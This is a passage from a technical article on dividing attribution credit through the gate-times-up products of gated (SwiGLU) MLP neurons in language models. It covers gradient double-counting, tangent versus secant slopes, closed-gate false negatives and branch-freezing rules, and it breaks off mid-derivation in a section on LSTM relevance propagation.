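# Attributing contributions through multiplicative gates in gated MLP layers

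## The gated neuron and the problem of dividing a product

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a score for every token that might come next. Attribution methods try to explain such a score by tracing it back through the network and assigning each internal component a number, called its credit, for its contribution. Credit is easy to assign when the network adds. If one component contributes 2 and another 3 to a sum of 5, their credits are 2 and 3. But most current language models also multiply. In their MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, each hidden unit computes two numbers from the same input and outputs their product, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how much of the product to credit to each factor. Researchers have proposed several rules for dividing it, and applying different rules to the same model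 and prompt can produce different diagrams of how the model reached its answer.

### The residual stream

Nearly all of these models are transformers: stacks of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer, which works on one position at a time. Neither layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to that vector, and the accumulating total is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe it as a running sum:

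$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + \mathrm{attn}^{(i)} + \mathrm{mlp}^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = \text{token embedding}$$

The input to any layer is therefore a sum over sources, which are the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention heads and neurons. Before the layer uses this sum, a normalisation step divides it by its root-mean-square, which depends on every source. Arora and colleagues treat this divisor as a constant, fixed at its value for the run being analysed, so each source again has a definite part in the layer's input.

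Some models complicate the sum. Google's Gemma-2 applies a second normalisation to a layer's output before adding it to the stream. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that using the raw outputs as the terms of the sum gave a median relative error of 0.94, while using the normalised outputs reduced it to about one part in ten million. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that carries four parallel streams and mixes them with matrices it computes from each input. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that Kimi K3 weights its connections across layers by attention scores. In the last two designs, a layer's input is still a weighted sum of earlier outputs if one also holds the mixing weights fixed.

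### The gated layer

The commonest gated MLP layer is SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(a) = a \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(a) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-a}}$$

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. For a single hidden unit, a gated neuron, the formula comes down to two dot products and a multiplication. The gate reading is $a = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$, the up reading is $b = w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$, and the activation is

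$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(a)\cdot b.$$

The neuron then adds $h$ times its output vector to the residual stream. The two factors of $h$ are the gate branch, $g = \mathrm{SiLU}(a)$, and the up branch, $u = b$. SiLU is roughly a soft switch. Its value is 3.93 at an input of 4, 1.76 at 2, zero at 0 and only −0.24 at −2.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives the example of a neuron whose gate vector aligns with "a verb comes next" and whose up and output vectors both align with the word "review". When the residual stream indicates that a verb comes next, the neuron strengthens whatever leaning towards or against "review" is already there. Otherwise, it does little. If one earlier component supplied the evidence for a verb and another supplied the leaning towards "review", the neuron's output required both.

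Google's Gemma models use the same layer with GELU in place of SiLU, where $\mathrm{GELU}(a) = a\,\Phi(a)$ and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gate-times-up structure is identical, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* notes.

*Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear branch by a branch passed through a sigmoid. They kept one branch linear so that gradients could pass back through it without shrinking during training. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) used gated units in the transformer's MLP layer and tried other functions in place of the sigmoid. Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third so that the extra weight matrix would not make the model larger. After 524,288 training steps, the ordinary layer with a ReLU (a function that sets negative values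 to zero) had a log-perplexity of 1.677 on held-out text, where lower is better. The gated layers reached 1.636 with Swish (SwiGLU) and 1.633 with GELU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement, but most of it seems to come from the multiplication and not from the shape of the gate, since a layer that multiplied two linear readings with no activation function reached 1.648.

SwiGLU is still the most widely adopted variant according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among its users. The developers of Solar Open compared their model with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen-3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and SiLU was the only component they found in all five, as the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) records. Some newer models change the formula at the extremes. DeepSeek's engineers clamp the linear component to between −10 and 10 and cap the gate component at 10, to keep training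 stable. Kimi K3 bends both branches smoothly towards a ceiling. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) gives its activation as

$$h = \big[4\tanh(a/4)\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(a)\big]\cdot\big[25\tanh(b/25)\big].$$

With a gate reading of 2 and an up reading of 3, this gives 4.86, compared with 5.28 for SwiGLU, and a zero in either reading still makes the product zero. The product is just as hard to divide. *Training nGPT* (2026) reports that the Nemotron-3 architecture uses a squared ReLU instead of SwiGLU. Each neuron there has only one reading, so there is no product between branches to divide.

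### Circuits, patching and conservation

A circuit graph is a diagram of the part of a model that produces one behaviour. Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph $C = (V, E)$ of the model's computation. The nodes $V$ are individual units, in this case gated neurons, though other researchers use the features of transcoders, which are learned stand-ins for MLP layers. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. The edges $E$ are directed, and each has a weight that expresses how strongly one node influences another. The behaviour is measured by a metric $m$, a single number computed from the model's output. In one of their tests, the model continues the phrase "The parents", and $m$ is the score of "are" minus the score of "is".

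The most direct way to find out what a node does is to change it. In activation patching, one runs the model on a prompt $x$, overwrites the node's activation $v(x)$ with its value in some other state $x'$, and records what happens to the metric:

$$\mathrm{patch}(v) = m(x) - m\big(x \mid v \leftarrow v(x')\big)$$

With this sign, a node that supports the behaviour gets a positive score. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) subtracts in the opposite order and averages over many pairs of prompts. The state $x'$ is the reference, which can be a paired counterfactual prompt, such as "The parent" for "The parents". Where no natural pair exists, researchers use zeros or the node's average over a dataset, and overwriting a node with either is called ablation. The same node can have different credits under different references.

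Activation patching needs a fresh run of the model for every node, which is slow when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching replaces the measured change with a linear estimate, the change in activation times the gradient:

$$\mathrm{attr}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

The gradient $\partial m/\partial v$ is the rate at which the metric changes with $v$, evaluated on the actual run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every node. If the reference is zero, the formula reduces to gradient-times-input, $v(x)\cdot \partial m/\partial v$. Both formulas would be exact if the metric were a linear function of $v$. In deep networks it is far from linear, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues aim to correct the resulting errors by changing how the backward pass treats each non-linear step.

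One property that many researchers want from credits is conservation. The credits of a set of sources should add up to the quantity they are supposed to explain:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{credit}_i = m(x) - m(x')$$

A credit of 2 can be read as two fifths of an effect of 5 only if the credits sum to the whole effect. In layered methods this requirement applies at every layer, so that no credit is added or lost during the backward pass.

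Papers often call this property completeness, which invites confusion, because the same word names a test of finished circuits. Write $m(C)$ for the metric when everything outside the circuit is ablated, $m(\bar C)$ for the metric when the circuit itself is ablated, $m(M)$ for the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with every node ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{circuit completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

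A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and a circuit completeness of 0, because removing it eliminates the behaviour. Arora and colleagues compute both metrics on the original model, regardless of any approximations used to calculate the attributions, so the metrics can be used to compare attribution rules.

### Node scores and edge scores

How much the division of a product matters depends on what one is scoring. Under gradient-times-input, the node score of a gated neuron with activation $h$ is $h\cdot\partial m/\partial h$. Here $h$ is a single number, and the derivative covers only the computation after it. The score does not depend on how the gate and up readings combined to make $h$, so it requires no split at this neuron.

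An edge into the neuron is another matter, since its weight has to express how much of $h$ came from one particular source. For a source neuron with activation $s$ and a target neuron with activation $t$, Arora and colleagues compute $s\cdot\partial t/\partial s$ and turn it into a flow of credit:

$$\mathrm{flow}(s \to t) = \frac{s\cdot \partial t/\partial s}{t}\times \mathrm{score}(t)$$

The fraction is the source's share in the target's activation, and the second factor is the target's credit for the output. The derivative $\partial t/\partial s$ has a term for each branch of the target, because the source may affect the gate reading, the up reading or both. An attribution method therefore has to specify how much credit each branch gets.

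Later products also affect node scores, except for neurons in the last MLP layer. For a neuron in an earlier layer, the gradient $\partial m/\partial h$ sums over every path from there to the output, and many of those paths run through gated neurons in later layers. Arora and colleagues show that plain gradients on their simplified model double the credit each time a path crosses such a layer, so they halve the gradient at each product (the half rule). For edges, they block gradients through the MLP layers between source and target so that each edge score measures only the direct effect. Their edge circuits became more faithful, but the fix is partial because the product inside the target remains.

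### Two sources, one product

A neuron small enough to work out by hand shows what the difficulty is. It has two sources. Source P adds 2 to the gate reading and 0 to the up reading. Source Q adds 0 to the gate reading and 3 to the up reading. The reference is zero, and nothing else feeds the neuron, so

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(2)\cdot 3 = 1.762\cdot 3 = 5.28.$$

Real sources usually add something to both readings, but if a neuron's gate and up vectors are perpendicular, a source that writes along one adds nothing to the other's reading. Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 models and found many neurons whose gate and up vectors are close to perpendicular, which makes the clean case, where a source adds to only one reading, more realistic.

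| Sources present | Gate reading | Up reading | Activation h |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| P only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Q only | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating P takes the activation from 5.28 to 0, and so does ablating Q. Each source therefore has an ablation effect of 5.28, and the two effects sum to 10.57 (before rounding), twice what there is to explain. One could also start from the empty neuron and add a single source. Then P contributes 0 and Q contributes 0, and the sum falls short by the whole activation. If the neuron simply added its readings, giving 2 + 3 = 5, removal and addition would agree on 2 and 3. Here they disagree because all of $h$ is an interaction term, the part of an output that exists only when both sources act together:

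$$h(P,Q) - h(P) - h(Q) + h(\varnothing) = 5.28 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 5.28$$

Each ablation effect correctly describes what happens when one source is removed and the other stays. But the effects aren't parts of a whole, so they don't divide the 5.28 between the sources.

Scaling the ablation effects to sum to the activation gives P and Q 2.64 each, but even the sign of a source's share can depend on how finely that source is divided. Suppose P is really two attention heads, one adding 4 to the gate reading and the other adding −2. The neuron's activation is still 5.28, but the ablation effects are now 6.00 for the first head, −6.50 for the second and 5.28 for Q, which sum to about 4.8 instead of 10.57. After scaling, the two heads together get −0.55, whereas P as a single source got 2.64.

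Conservation alone does not determine how to divide the credit, because it only requires the credits of P and Q to add up to 5.28, which is one equation with two unknowns. Giving everything to P satisfies it, and so does giving everything to Q or 2.64 to each. Whoever draws the graph has to choose a further condition that the arithmetic does not supply, and that choice changes the graph. If a researcher prunes every edge with a weight below 3, the first division leaves only the edge from P, the second leaves only the edge from Q, and the third leaves the neuron with no inputs.

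## What ordinary gradients report at the product

The easiest way to divide credit for a product between its factors is to use ordinary gradients, which deep-learning software already computes to train models. Gradient-times-input and attribution patching use these gradients unaltered. At a gated neuron, the product rule then gives each factor credit for the whole product.

### Why the credits come to twice the activation

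Write the activation as $h = g\cdot u$. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so $\partial h/\partial g = u$ and $\partial h/\partial u = g$. Gradient-times-input multiplies each derivative by the factor's own value:

$$g\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial g} = gu = h, \qquad u\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial u} = ug = h.$$

The gate and up branches each get $h$, for a total of $2h$. Like the ablation effects of P and Q, each number is reasonable alone, but the two don't add up to $h$ because each is computed with the other factor at its full value.

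The same thing happens to sources. It is easiest to see in a purely bilinear neuron, $h = ab$, which multiplies its two readings with no activation function (Shazeer tried such a layer). Let source $i$ add $a_i$ to the gate reading and $b_i$ to the up reading. Its credit is $a_i b + a\,b_i$, and summing over all sources gives

$$\sum_i (a_i b + a\,b_i) = ab + ab = 2h.$$

The small neuron from the last section reads 2 from P and 3 from Q, so its bilinear activation is 6. P gets a credit of 2 · 3 = 6, and Q gets 3 · 2 = 6.

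Arora and colleagues derive the doubling this way and then again from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying all its inputs by $t$ multiplies its output by $t^k$. Differentiating $f(tx) = t^k f(x)$ with respect to $t$, and then setting $t = 1$, gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\,f(x).$$

The left side is the total credit under gradient-times-input. A linear layer has degree 1, so its credits add up to its output. A bilinear neuron has degree 2, since doubling every source doubles both readings and quadruples the product, so its credits add up to twice its output. This holds for any number of sources, however they are distributed over the two branches, as long as the readings contain no constant (bias) term.

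A single source that feeds both branches gets all of the doubled credit. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from attention, where a transformer multiplies queries by keys that it computes from the same vectors. An input of 3 passes through weights of 4 and 5 to give 12 and 15, whose product is 180. The gradient is 4 · 15 + 12 · 5 = 120, so the estimated effect of removing the input is 3 · 120 = 360, but the true effect is 180. The estimate is too large because each term of the product rule holds one factor fixed, while in the network both factors change together. The paper lists the gate product in MLP layers as one of three places in a transformer where this happens.

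### What SiLU adds

A real gate branch is $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)$ and not $a$, and that changes the factor of 2. Writing σ for the sigmoid, the derivative of SiLU is

$$\mathrm{SiLU}'(a) = \sigma(a)\big(1 + a(1-\sigma(a))\big),$$

which equals 1.091 at $a = 2$. For the neuron with sources P and Q, gradient-times-input then gives

$$\text{P: } 2\cdot 1.091\cdot 3 = 6.54, \qquad \text{Q: } 3\cdot 1.762 = 5.28.$$

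The total credit is 11.83, which is 2.24 times the activation of 5.28, and P's credit alone exceeds the activation. In a circuit graph that uses the flow formula of Arora and colleagues with plain gradients, the edge from P would carry 124% of the neuron's credit and the edge from Q would carry 100%.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, isolate the extra amount. They studied Mamba, a family of language models that replaces attention with a recurrent memory but also uses SiLU and multiplicative gates. Passing a credit back through SiLU with ordinary gradients, they found, leaves a residual term beyond the amount that conservation allows. In the present notation,

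$$a\cdot\mathrm{SiLU}'(a) = \mathrm{SiLU}(a) + \sigma'(a)\,a^2.$$

For P the residual is 0.105 · 4 · 3 = 1.26, which is the gap between 6.54 and 5.28. They also derive an error at the multiplicative gate itself, a "spurious doubling", and the two errors compound. When they added up gradient-times-input credits for a 130-million-parameter Mamba model on sentences from film reviews, the sums were far from the model's output scores.

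Dividing the total credit by $h$ gives a formula for the factor at any gate reading:

$$\frac{a\,\mathrm{SiLU}'(a)\,b + \mathrm{SiLU}(a)\,b}{\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\,b} = 2 + a\,(1-\sigma(a)).$$

This factor can be read as a local version of Euler's degree. If every source of the P and Q neuron grows by 1%, the activation grows by about 2.2%. The factor peaks at 2.28 when the gate reading is 1.28 and falls back towards 2 as the gate opens further. For the GELU gates in Google's Gemma models, the same calculation at $a = 2$ gives 2.11. So "double" fairly describes what plain gradients do when the gate is open, but not when the gate reading is negative, because the factor then falls below 2 and eventually changes sign.

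### Comparing two prompts

All of this used zero as the reference. Attribution patching more often compares two prompts, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and there the same product rule can be almost right. Let $g$ and $u$ be the branch values on the actual run, and let Δg and Δu be the amounts by which they exceed their values on the other prompt. The linear estimate of the change in $h$ is $u\,\Delta g + g\,\Delta u$. The true change is

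$$gu - (g-\Delta g)(u-\Delta u) = u\,\Delta g + g\,\Delta u - \Delta g\,\Delta u.$$

The estimate therefore exceeds the true change by exactly Δg · Δu. Suppose $g$ rises from 1 on the other prompt to 2 on the actual one, and $u$ rises from 3 to 4. The estimate is 4 · 1 + 2 · 1 = 6, but the product rises from 3 to 8, a change of 5. The excess is Δg · Δu = 1 · 1 = 1.

Zero-reference doubling is the extreme case of this formula. If the reference is zero, then Δg is all of $g$ and Δu is all of $u$, and the excess Δg · Δu is the whole activation. When both branches change by the same fraction of their actual values, the overestimate shrinks along with the change:

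| Change in each branch | Estimated change in h | True change in h | Estimate divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.99% | 1.005 |
| 10% | 20% | 19% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 100% | 75% | 1.33 |
| 100% (zero reference) | 200% | 100% | 2 |

The estimate can also be too low. If $g$ rises from 1 to 2 while $u$ falls from 4 to 3, the estimate is 3 · 1 − 2 · 1 = 1, but the true change is 6 − 4 = 2. If the two prompts differ in only one branch, Δg or Δu is zero and the product contributes no error.

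In practice a source changes the readings, and the curve of SiLU also adds a little error. Plain gradients double-count against a zero reference but are nearly right for small changes. For example, if the P and Q neuron had readings of 1.9 and 2.9 on the other prompt instead of 2 and 3, the estimate would be 0.503 and the true change 0.492. The estimates are presumably less accurate for the neurons that decide between "are" and "is", since these are likely to be among the neurons whose readings differ most between the two prompts. They are also the neurons that a researcher building a circuit most wants to find.

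The estimate also depends on which run supplies the gradient. With the gradient from the other prompt, the first example gives 3 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 4, which is 1 too low, whereas the earlier estimate of 6 was 1 too high. A gradient halfway between the two runs gives 3.5 · 1 + 1.5 · 1 = 5, which is exact for a pure product. Researchers are still studying how much the evaluation point matters in whole models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares gradients at one endpoint with gradients at the midpoint and cites the adequacy of the first-order estimate as an open problem.

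For networks in general, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of attribution patching as a second-order term plus a remainder. The second-order term is $\tfrac12\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$, where δ is the change in an activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric (the Hessian). For a lone product, this term equals Δg · Δu and the remainder is zero, so the gate error is a special case of their formula. They trace most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component and little of it to curvature at the component itself. Gated neurons are one source of downstream curvature, since each multiplies two values computed from its input, but Zhang and Wang do not measure how much of the error comes from gates.

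They also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate, and set 0.3 as the threshold above which to distrust an estimate. The score is 1/6, or 0.17, for the pair of prompts above with the estimate of 6, so that estimate would pass. With a zero reference, the score for a product is always 0.5, so the doubled credit would fail.

### Two slopes for one gate

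To pass credit back through SiLU, a method needs a slope that relates the gate branch to the gate reading. Ordinary gradients use the tangent slope, $\mathrm{SiLU}'(a)$. The alternative is the secant slope, $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)/a = \sigma(a)$, which is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point on the curve. Arora and colleagues use the secant, as do Rezaei Jafari and colleagues in *RelP*. Both compute the sigmoid in the forward pass and treat it as a constant in the backward pass, so that SiLU becomes multiplication by a fixed number.

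For the P and Q neuron, the secant slope is 0.881, so P's credit becomes 2 · 0.881 · 3 = 5.28, the same as Q's. The total is 10.57, exactly twice the activation, because the secant removes the surplus that SiLU adds but not the doubling from the product.

The two slopes are close for open gates but not for closed ones. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that SiLU has a minimum of about −0.28 at a reading of about −1.28. As the reading becomes more negative than this, SiLU rises towards zero, so the tangent slope is negative there, while the secant slope is a sigmoid and is always positive.

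| Gate reading a | SiLU(a) | Tangent slope | Secant slope | Total gradient credit divided by h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.928 | 1.053 | 0.982 | 2.07 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.091 | 0.881 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.928 | 0.731 | 2.27 |
| −1 | −0.269 | 0.072 | 0.269 | 1.27 |
| −2 | −0.238 | −0.091 | 0.119 | 0.24 |
| −4 | −0.072 | −0.053 | 0.018 | −1.93 |
| −6 | −0.015 | −0.012 | 0.002 | −3.99 |

When the gate reading is −2, the tangent and secant slopes give opposite signs to the edge from a source that feeds the gate. For example, if the up reading is 3 and the source contributes −1 of the −2, its credit is +0.27 with the tangent slope and −0.36 with the secant slope. The tangent graph would show the source raising the neuron's activation, and the secant graph would show the source lowering it.

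The tangent and secant slopes are each right for a different question. Removing that one source moves the gate reading from −2 to −1 and the activation from −0.72 to −0.81, so the source was raising the activation by 0.09. The tangent gives this effect the right sign, though its credit is three times too large. Compared with a reading of zero, the whole gate reading of −2 lowers the activation from 0 to −0.72. The secant gives this effect exactly, as −2 · 0.119 · 3 = −0.72, while the tangent gives +0.54. However, a graph built on the secant can never show that pushing a closed gate further shut brings a negative activation closer to zero, because the secant's slope is positive.

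This matters because negative gate readings can contribute to a neuron's output. Gerstner and Schütze found clear cases in which a weakly negative gate reading shapes what the neuron does. The gate branch is then slightly negative, so the activation has the opposite sign to the up reading. Treating SiLU as a smooth ReLU would miss those neurons.

Widely open gates also seem to be rare. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of gate readings exceeded 0.88 in trained SwiGLU models with 9 million parameters, and 5.0% did in models with 30 million. Those readings accounted for 49% and 55% of the summed squares of the gated products, so about half of the total came from gates that were barely open or closed. The figures don't show how many readings lay below −1.28, where the slopes disagree in sign, and the models are tiny by current standards.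 Still, a researcher who checks an attribution rule only on widely open gates covers a small minority of cases.

### What a closed gate hides

The other failure at the gate concerns size. Suppose a third source, R, adds −8 to a gate reading that would otherwise be 2, so that the reading on the actual run is −6, and let the up reading be 3. The neuron is practically silent, with an activation of −0.04. Without R the reading would go from −6 to 2, and the activation would rise by

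$$3\cdot\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(2) - \mathrm{SiLU}(-6)\big) = 5.33.$$

The gradient at −6 predicts a change of 8 · (−0.0123) · 3 = −0.30. This estimate gives R a small effect with the wrong sign, even though R is the only reason the neuron is silent. The secant slope gives the right sign, but the predicted change is only 0.06.

Whether the neuron stays in the graph depends on the reference. With a reference of zero, its node score is its tiny activation times a gradient, and a pruning step will probably discard it. If the reference is a second prompt on which the gate is open, the neuron's activation differs by more than 5 between the prompts, and its node score can be large enough to keep it in the graph. The graph would still lack the edge that explains this difference.

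Reversing the roles of the prompts turns the underestimate into an overestimate. If the gate is open on the actual run, at 2, and closed on the other prompt, at −6, the tangent slope of 1.091 gives an estimated change of 26.2, almost five times the true 5.33. Overestimates are less of a problem than underestimates, because researchers can patch the highest-scoring components directly and discard the false alarms, but they don't check edges that scored close to zero.

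Attribution patching has had the same problem in attention. In *AtP*\*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared its estimates with exact activation patching in Pythia language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found many false negatives, components with a large true effect but a low estimated one, among the queries and keys, which determine how much attention one position pays to another. The usual cause was saturation. An attention weight already close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in its score, so its gradient is small even when patching from the other prompt would change the weight completely.

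When only one key varies, the attention weight is a sigmoid of its score, the same function used in SiLU. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score changes by about log(1/α). For a sigmoid with input −6, that change is about 6, which brings the input back to zero. Unlike attention, which saturates at both ends, SiLU flattens only on the negative side, so an open gate has a slope near 1 and doesn't produce this kind of false negative.

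### Do the published fixes reach the gate?

For attention, Kramár and colleagues avoided using the gradient through the saturated step. They inserted the other prompt's query or key, recomputed the attention weights exactly and used gradients only from that point on. This took less compute than two extra forward passes and removed many of the false negatives. In an appendix on edges, they note that an MLP's activation function can also saturate, and they sketch a similar remedy in which the source's change is carried forward to the neuron's input, the neuron is recomputed and the resulting change is multiplied by the gradient. But their sketch only covers neurons with a single input reading. They ran their experiments on Pythia models, which have no gated MLP layers, and scored nodes rather than edges.

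Other corrections address the gate only indirectly. Edin and colleagues work on a different problem in attention, where gradients vanish because positions that carry similar information compensate for one another. Their correction only halves the gradient at the MLP gate, which would turn R's −0.30 into −0.15. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the underestimate at flat points as a known failure of edge attribution patching. The remedy it gives is integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path between the two runs. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), Zhang, Zheng and Wang patch a small sample of components exactly and use the typical error to adjust the rest. This adjustment is unlikely to help much with a gate that is closed on one particular prompt.

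The second-order correction of Zhang and Wang looks more promising, since it adds the missing curvature term and requires one more backward pass. For a pure product it recovers the true change exactly. But SiLU curves downwards at −6, so for R's effect on the closed gate the correction moves the estimate from −0.30 to −1.24, further from the true 5.33. Their multi-step version splits the change into equal parts and applies the correction at each, and with five steps it gives 5.17. Their reliability score would also flag the original estimate, with a value of 3.2. In a full model, though, that score covers everything downstream of a component at once, so one closed gate among thousands of neurons might barely change it. Zhang and Wang tested models with gated layers, including Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, but they scored attention heads and, in Qwen, the outputs of whole MLP layers, so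 their results provide little evidence about individual gates.

General corrections could help, and there is one sketch for ordinary neurons, but none of this work tests a fix on the individual gates of a gated MLP. The sketch by Kramár and colleagues would be simple to extend by computing both readings without the source and then recomputing $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\cdot b$, which gives R its full effect of 5.33. But the resulting credits would be single-source ablation effects, which are 5.28 each for P and Q, so the doubling would return.

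Recomputing the neuron for one source at a time also fails if several sources hold the gate shut together. Suppose R consists of eight attention heads, each adding −1 to the gate reading. Removing any one of them moves the reading from −6 to −5 and changes the activation by −0.06. Each head therefore appears negligible, although removing all eight would raise the activation by 5.33.

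## Holding one branch fixed

The simplest fix for the doubling is to follow only one of the two branches back from the product. The backward pass treats the other branch's value as a constant (freezes it), so no credit flows through that branch. Researchers who do this usually freeze the gate, for a reason that comes from LSTMs, an older kind of network.

### The layer becomes linear

*Spike No More* (2023), a work on unstable training runs, writes the derivative of a SwiGLU layer as a sum of two terms, one for each branch. In the present notation, where diag(v) is the matrix with the entries of v on its diagonal,

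$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{MLP}}{\partial x} = \underbrace{W_{\text{down}}\,\mathrm{diag}(W_{\text{up}}x)\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}'(W_{\text{gate}}x)\big)\,W_{\text{gate}}}_{\text{through the gate}} + \underbrace{W_{\text{down}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\big)\,W_{\text{up}}}_{\text{through the up branch}}$$

Freezing the gate deletes the first term. Gradient-times-input then multiplies the second term by $x$, and the result is

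$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big) = \mathrm{MLP}(x),$$

which is exactly the layer's output. For a single neuron, the activation becomes $h = g^*b$, where $g^*$ is the gate's value on this run. A source that adds $b_i$ to the up reading gets a credit of $g^*b_i$, and these credits sum to $g^*b = h$. The sum needs no correction, however many sources there are, provided the up projection has no bias term.

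For the P and Q neuron, P adds nothing to the up reading, so its credit is 0. Q gets 1.762 · 3 = 5.28, the entire activation. If P had supplied 1 of the 3 units in the up reading, it would get 1.76 and Q would get 3.52, but P would still get no credit for its 2 units in the gate reading.

Each credit is also the exact effect of a possible intervention. Removing Q's part of the up reading while holding the gate at 1.762 would lower the neuron's output by 5.28, which is Q's credit. Because the frozen layer is linear, splitting a source into parts doesn't change its total credit. With scaled ablation effects, P's share was 2.64 when P was treated as one source but −0.55 when it was split into two attention heads.

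### The mirror case

One can instead freeze the up branch at its value $b^*$. The neuron is then $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\cdot b^*$, which is still nonlinear in the gate reading $a$, so an extra step is needed to make it linear. Using the tangent slope would again give P 6.54. Holding the secant slope constant makes the neuron linear in $a$, and gives P 5.28 and Q zero.

In PyTorch, a common deep-learning library, `detach()` returns a tensor with the same value and no gradient. Both versions take a few lines:

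```python
# Gate frozen: credit flows through the up branch only
g = silu(W_gate @ x).detach()
h = g * (W_up @ x)

# Up branch frozen: credit flows through the gate only
a = W_gate @ x
g = a * sigmoid(a).detach()        # secant slope
h = g * (W_up @ x).detach()
```

The forward pass computes the same numbers as before in both cases, so the model's predictions don't change.

| Rule | Credit to P | Credit to Q | Total (activation 5.28) |
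|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 6.54 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
| Gate frozen | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| Up branch frozen, secant slope | 5.28 | 0 | 5.28 |
| Up branch frozen, tangent slope | 6.54 | 0 | 6.54 |

Conservation under freezing depends on using zero as the reference. In the earlier comparison of two prompts, the gate branch rises from 1 to 2, the up branch from 3 to 4, and their product by 5. Freezing the gate at its actual value gives an estimated change of 2 · 1 = 2, freezing the up branch gives 4 · 1 = 4, and plain gradients gave 6. None of these matches the actual change of 5. If the two prompts differ only in the gate, the gate-frozen estimate is zero however much the activation changes. A researcher comparing "The parents" with "The parent" therefore can't assume that freezing will be exact, as it is against zero.

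### The argument from LSTMs

Since both versions conserve credit, the choice between them needs another argument. The best-known one concerns the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. At each step it computes a signal $z_t$ from the new item and its own previous output, and updates the memory $c_t$ by

$$c_t = i_t\cdot z_t + f_t\cdot c_{t-1}.$$

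The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the signal enters the memory, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept. Both are sigmoids, so they lie between 0 and 1. A third gate scales the memory's output.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, needed a rule for these products. They were extending layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output score and hands it back layer by layer, conserving the total. Their rule, later named signal-take-all, gives the gate nothing and the signal everything:

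$$R_{\text{gate}} = 0, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = R_{\text{product}},$$

where $R$ is the credit. It amounts to freezing the gate. They argued that the gate has already done its work in the forward pass, where it decides how much of the signal to keep, so the product's credit already reflects it. The same holds for the P and Q neuron. Had the gate reading been 1 instead of 2, Q's credit would have been 0.731 · 3 = 2.19 instead of 5.28. The gate sets the size of Q's credit without receiving any.

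Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, put the intuition more generally: the gates are there to control the flow of information, and "not to be information themselves". They also gave a mathematical justification, which uses a Taylor expansion. The idea is to treat the product's credit as a function of the two readings that feed it, find a nearby point where the function is zero (a root), and expand around that point. Each reading's first-order term is then its share. For an LSTM product the function is

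$$R(z_g, z_s) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z_g)\cdot\tanh(z_s)\cdot c,$$

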